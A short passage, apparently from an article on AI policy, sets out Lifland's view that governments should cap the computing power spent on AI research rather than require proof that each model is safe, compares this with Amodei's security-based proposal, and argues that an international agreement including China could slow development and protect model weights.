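Lifland agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous training, but would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research than make them prove that each model is safe. Such a limit would give security teams more time but would not require companies to improve security, whereas Amodei's proposal would make training depend on better security. Lifland also thinks that making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so will probably require an international agreement. An agreement that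 included China could also help protect model weights, because China is one of the states most able to steal them.
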